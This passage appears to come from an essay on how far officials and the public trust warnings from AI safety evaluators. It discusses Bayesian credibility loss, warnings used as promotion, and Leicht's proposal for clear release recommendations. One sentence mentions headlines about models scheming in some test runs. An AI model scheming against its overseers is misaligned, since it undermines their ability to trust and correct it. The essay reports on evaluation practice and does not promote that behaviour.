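An evaluator who had said there was a 5% chance of harm would keep most of the official's confidence through ten harmless releases, but one who left the official thinking the chance was 80% would lose nearly all of it after three. "We cannot rule it out" is consistent with either estimate, so an evaluator who says only that takes a considerable risk with their credibility. If safeguards prevented the harm, a harmless release is even weaker evidence that the evaluator was wrong. A successful epidemic warning can look like a false alarm for the same reason.

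The calculation shows how an official ought to react, but real officials may be less patient. Leicht argues from incentives and gives no data on what officials believe. The health departments' experience supports him only in part, because their staff lost faith in forecasts that had visibly failed, and a warning about a rare catastrophe seldom fails visibly.

### Warnings as promotion

Other critics see the warnings as advertising. A model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack must be good at programming, so customers and investors can also take a frightening test result as a sign that the product is powerful. Leicht believes developers have used mildly alarming results to their advantage by choosing what to feature in system cards and which evaluators get access. He adds that a headline about a model scheming is almost as striking if the model schemed in 1% of runs as in 50%, so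 evaluators have little incentive to report the rate prominently.

The suspicion extends to the evaluators. Leicht notes that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with the policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations. He gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who was involved in drafting California's AI safety bill SB 1047 and also in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it lost the bill political support.

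A result can be true even if the company reporting it benefits from it. If outside testers with no stake in the sale repeat the test and get the same answer, the company's motive hardly matters. A warning can also hurt the company, because it may have to add safeguards that annoy customers, and because the warning gives legislators a reason to regulate. A company that wanted only publicity could promote its coding benchmark scores instead.

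This reply works better for individual test results than for a developer's choice of what to publish. The ideal commercial message is that a model is powerful enough to be dangerous but that the company has the danger under control. A developer has reason both to emphasise alarming abilities and to conclude that the overall risk is low, so outsiders should check both claims.

In Kreps and Kriner's experiments, criticism of the COVID-19 models changed people's minds when it came from an unexpected source. A warning about AI risks might likewise carry more weight from a company that delayed its own product because of it, or from a reviewer known for playing down such risks. This is a guess, since the experiments concerned American party politics.

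The two worries make it hard for evaluators to know how strongly to word their warnings. Stronger language might get officials to act, but it would look more like promotion and would do more damage to evaluators' credibility if no harm followed. Leicht proposes attaching a clear recommendation to each set of results, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and stating whether the results concern the current model or future ones. A recommendation not to release a product is hard to mistake for promotion. Clear recommendations would also let outsiders count later how often evaluators had raised false alarms.

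Evaluators have good reasons to hesitate before making a recommendation on release. It requires judging which risks are worth taking, which goes beyond reporting test results. Evaluators who rely on a company for access may also find it awkward to advise against releasing its main product. Leicht accepts that a separate body could combine several evaluators' results and make the recommendation, leaving the evaluators to report what they measured.
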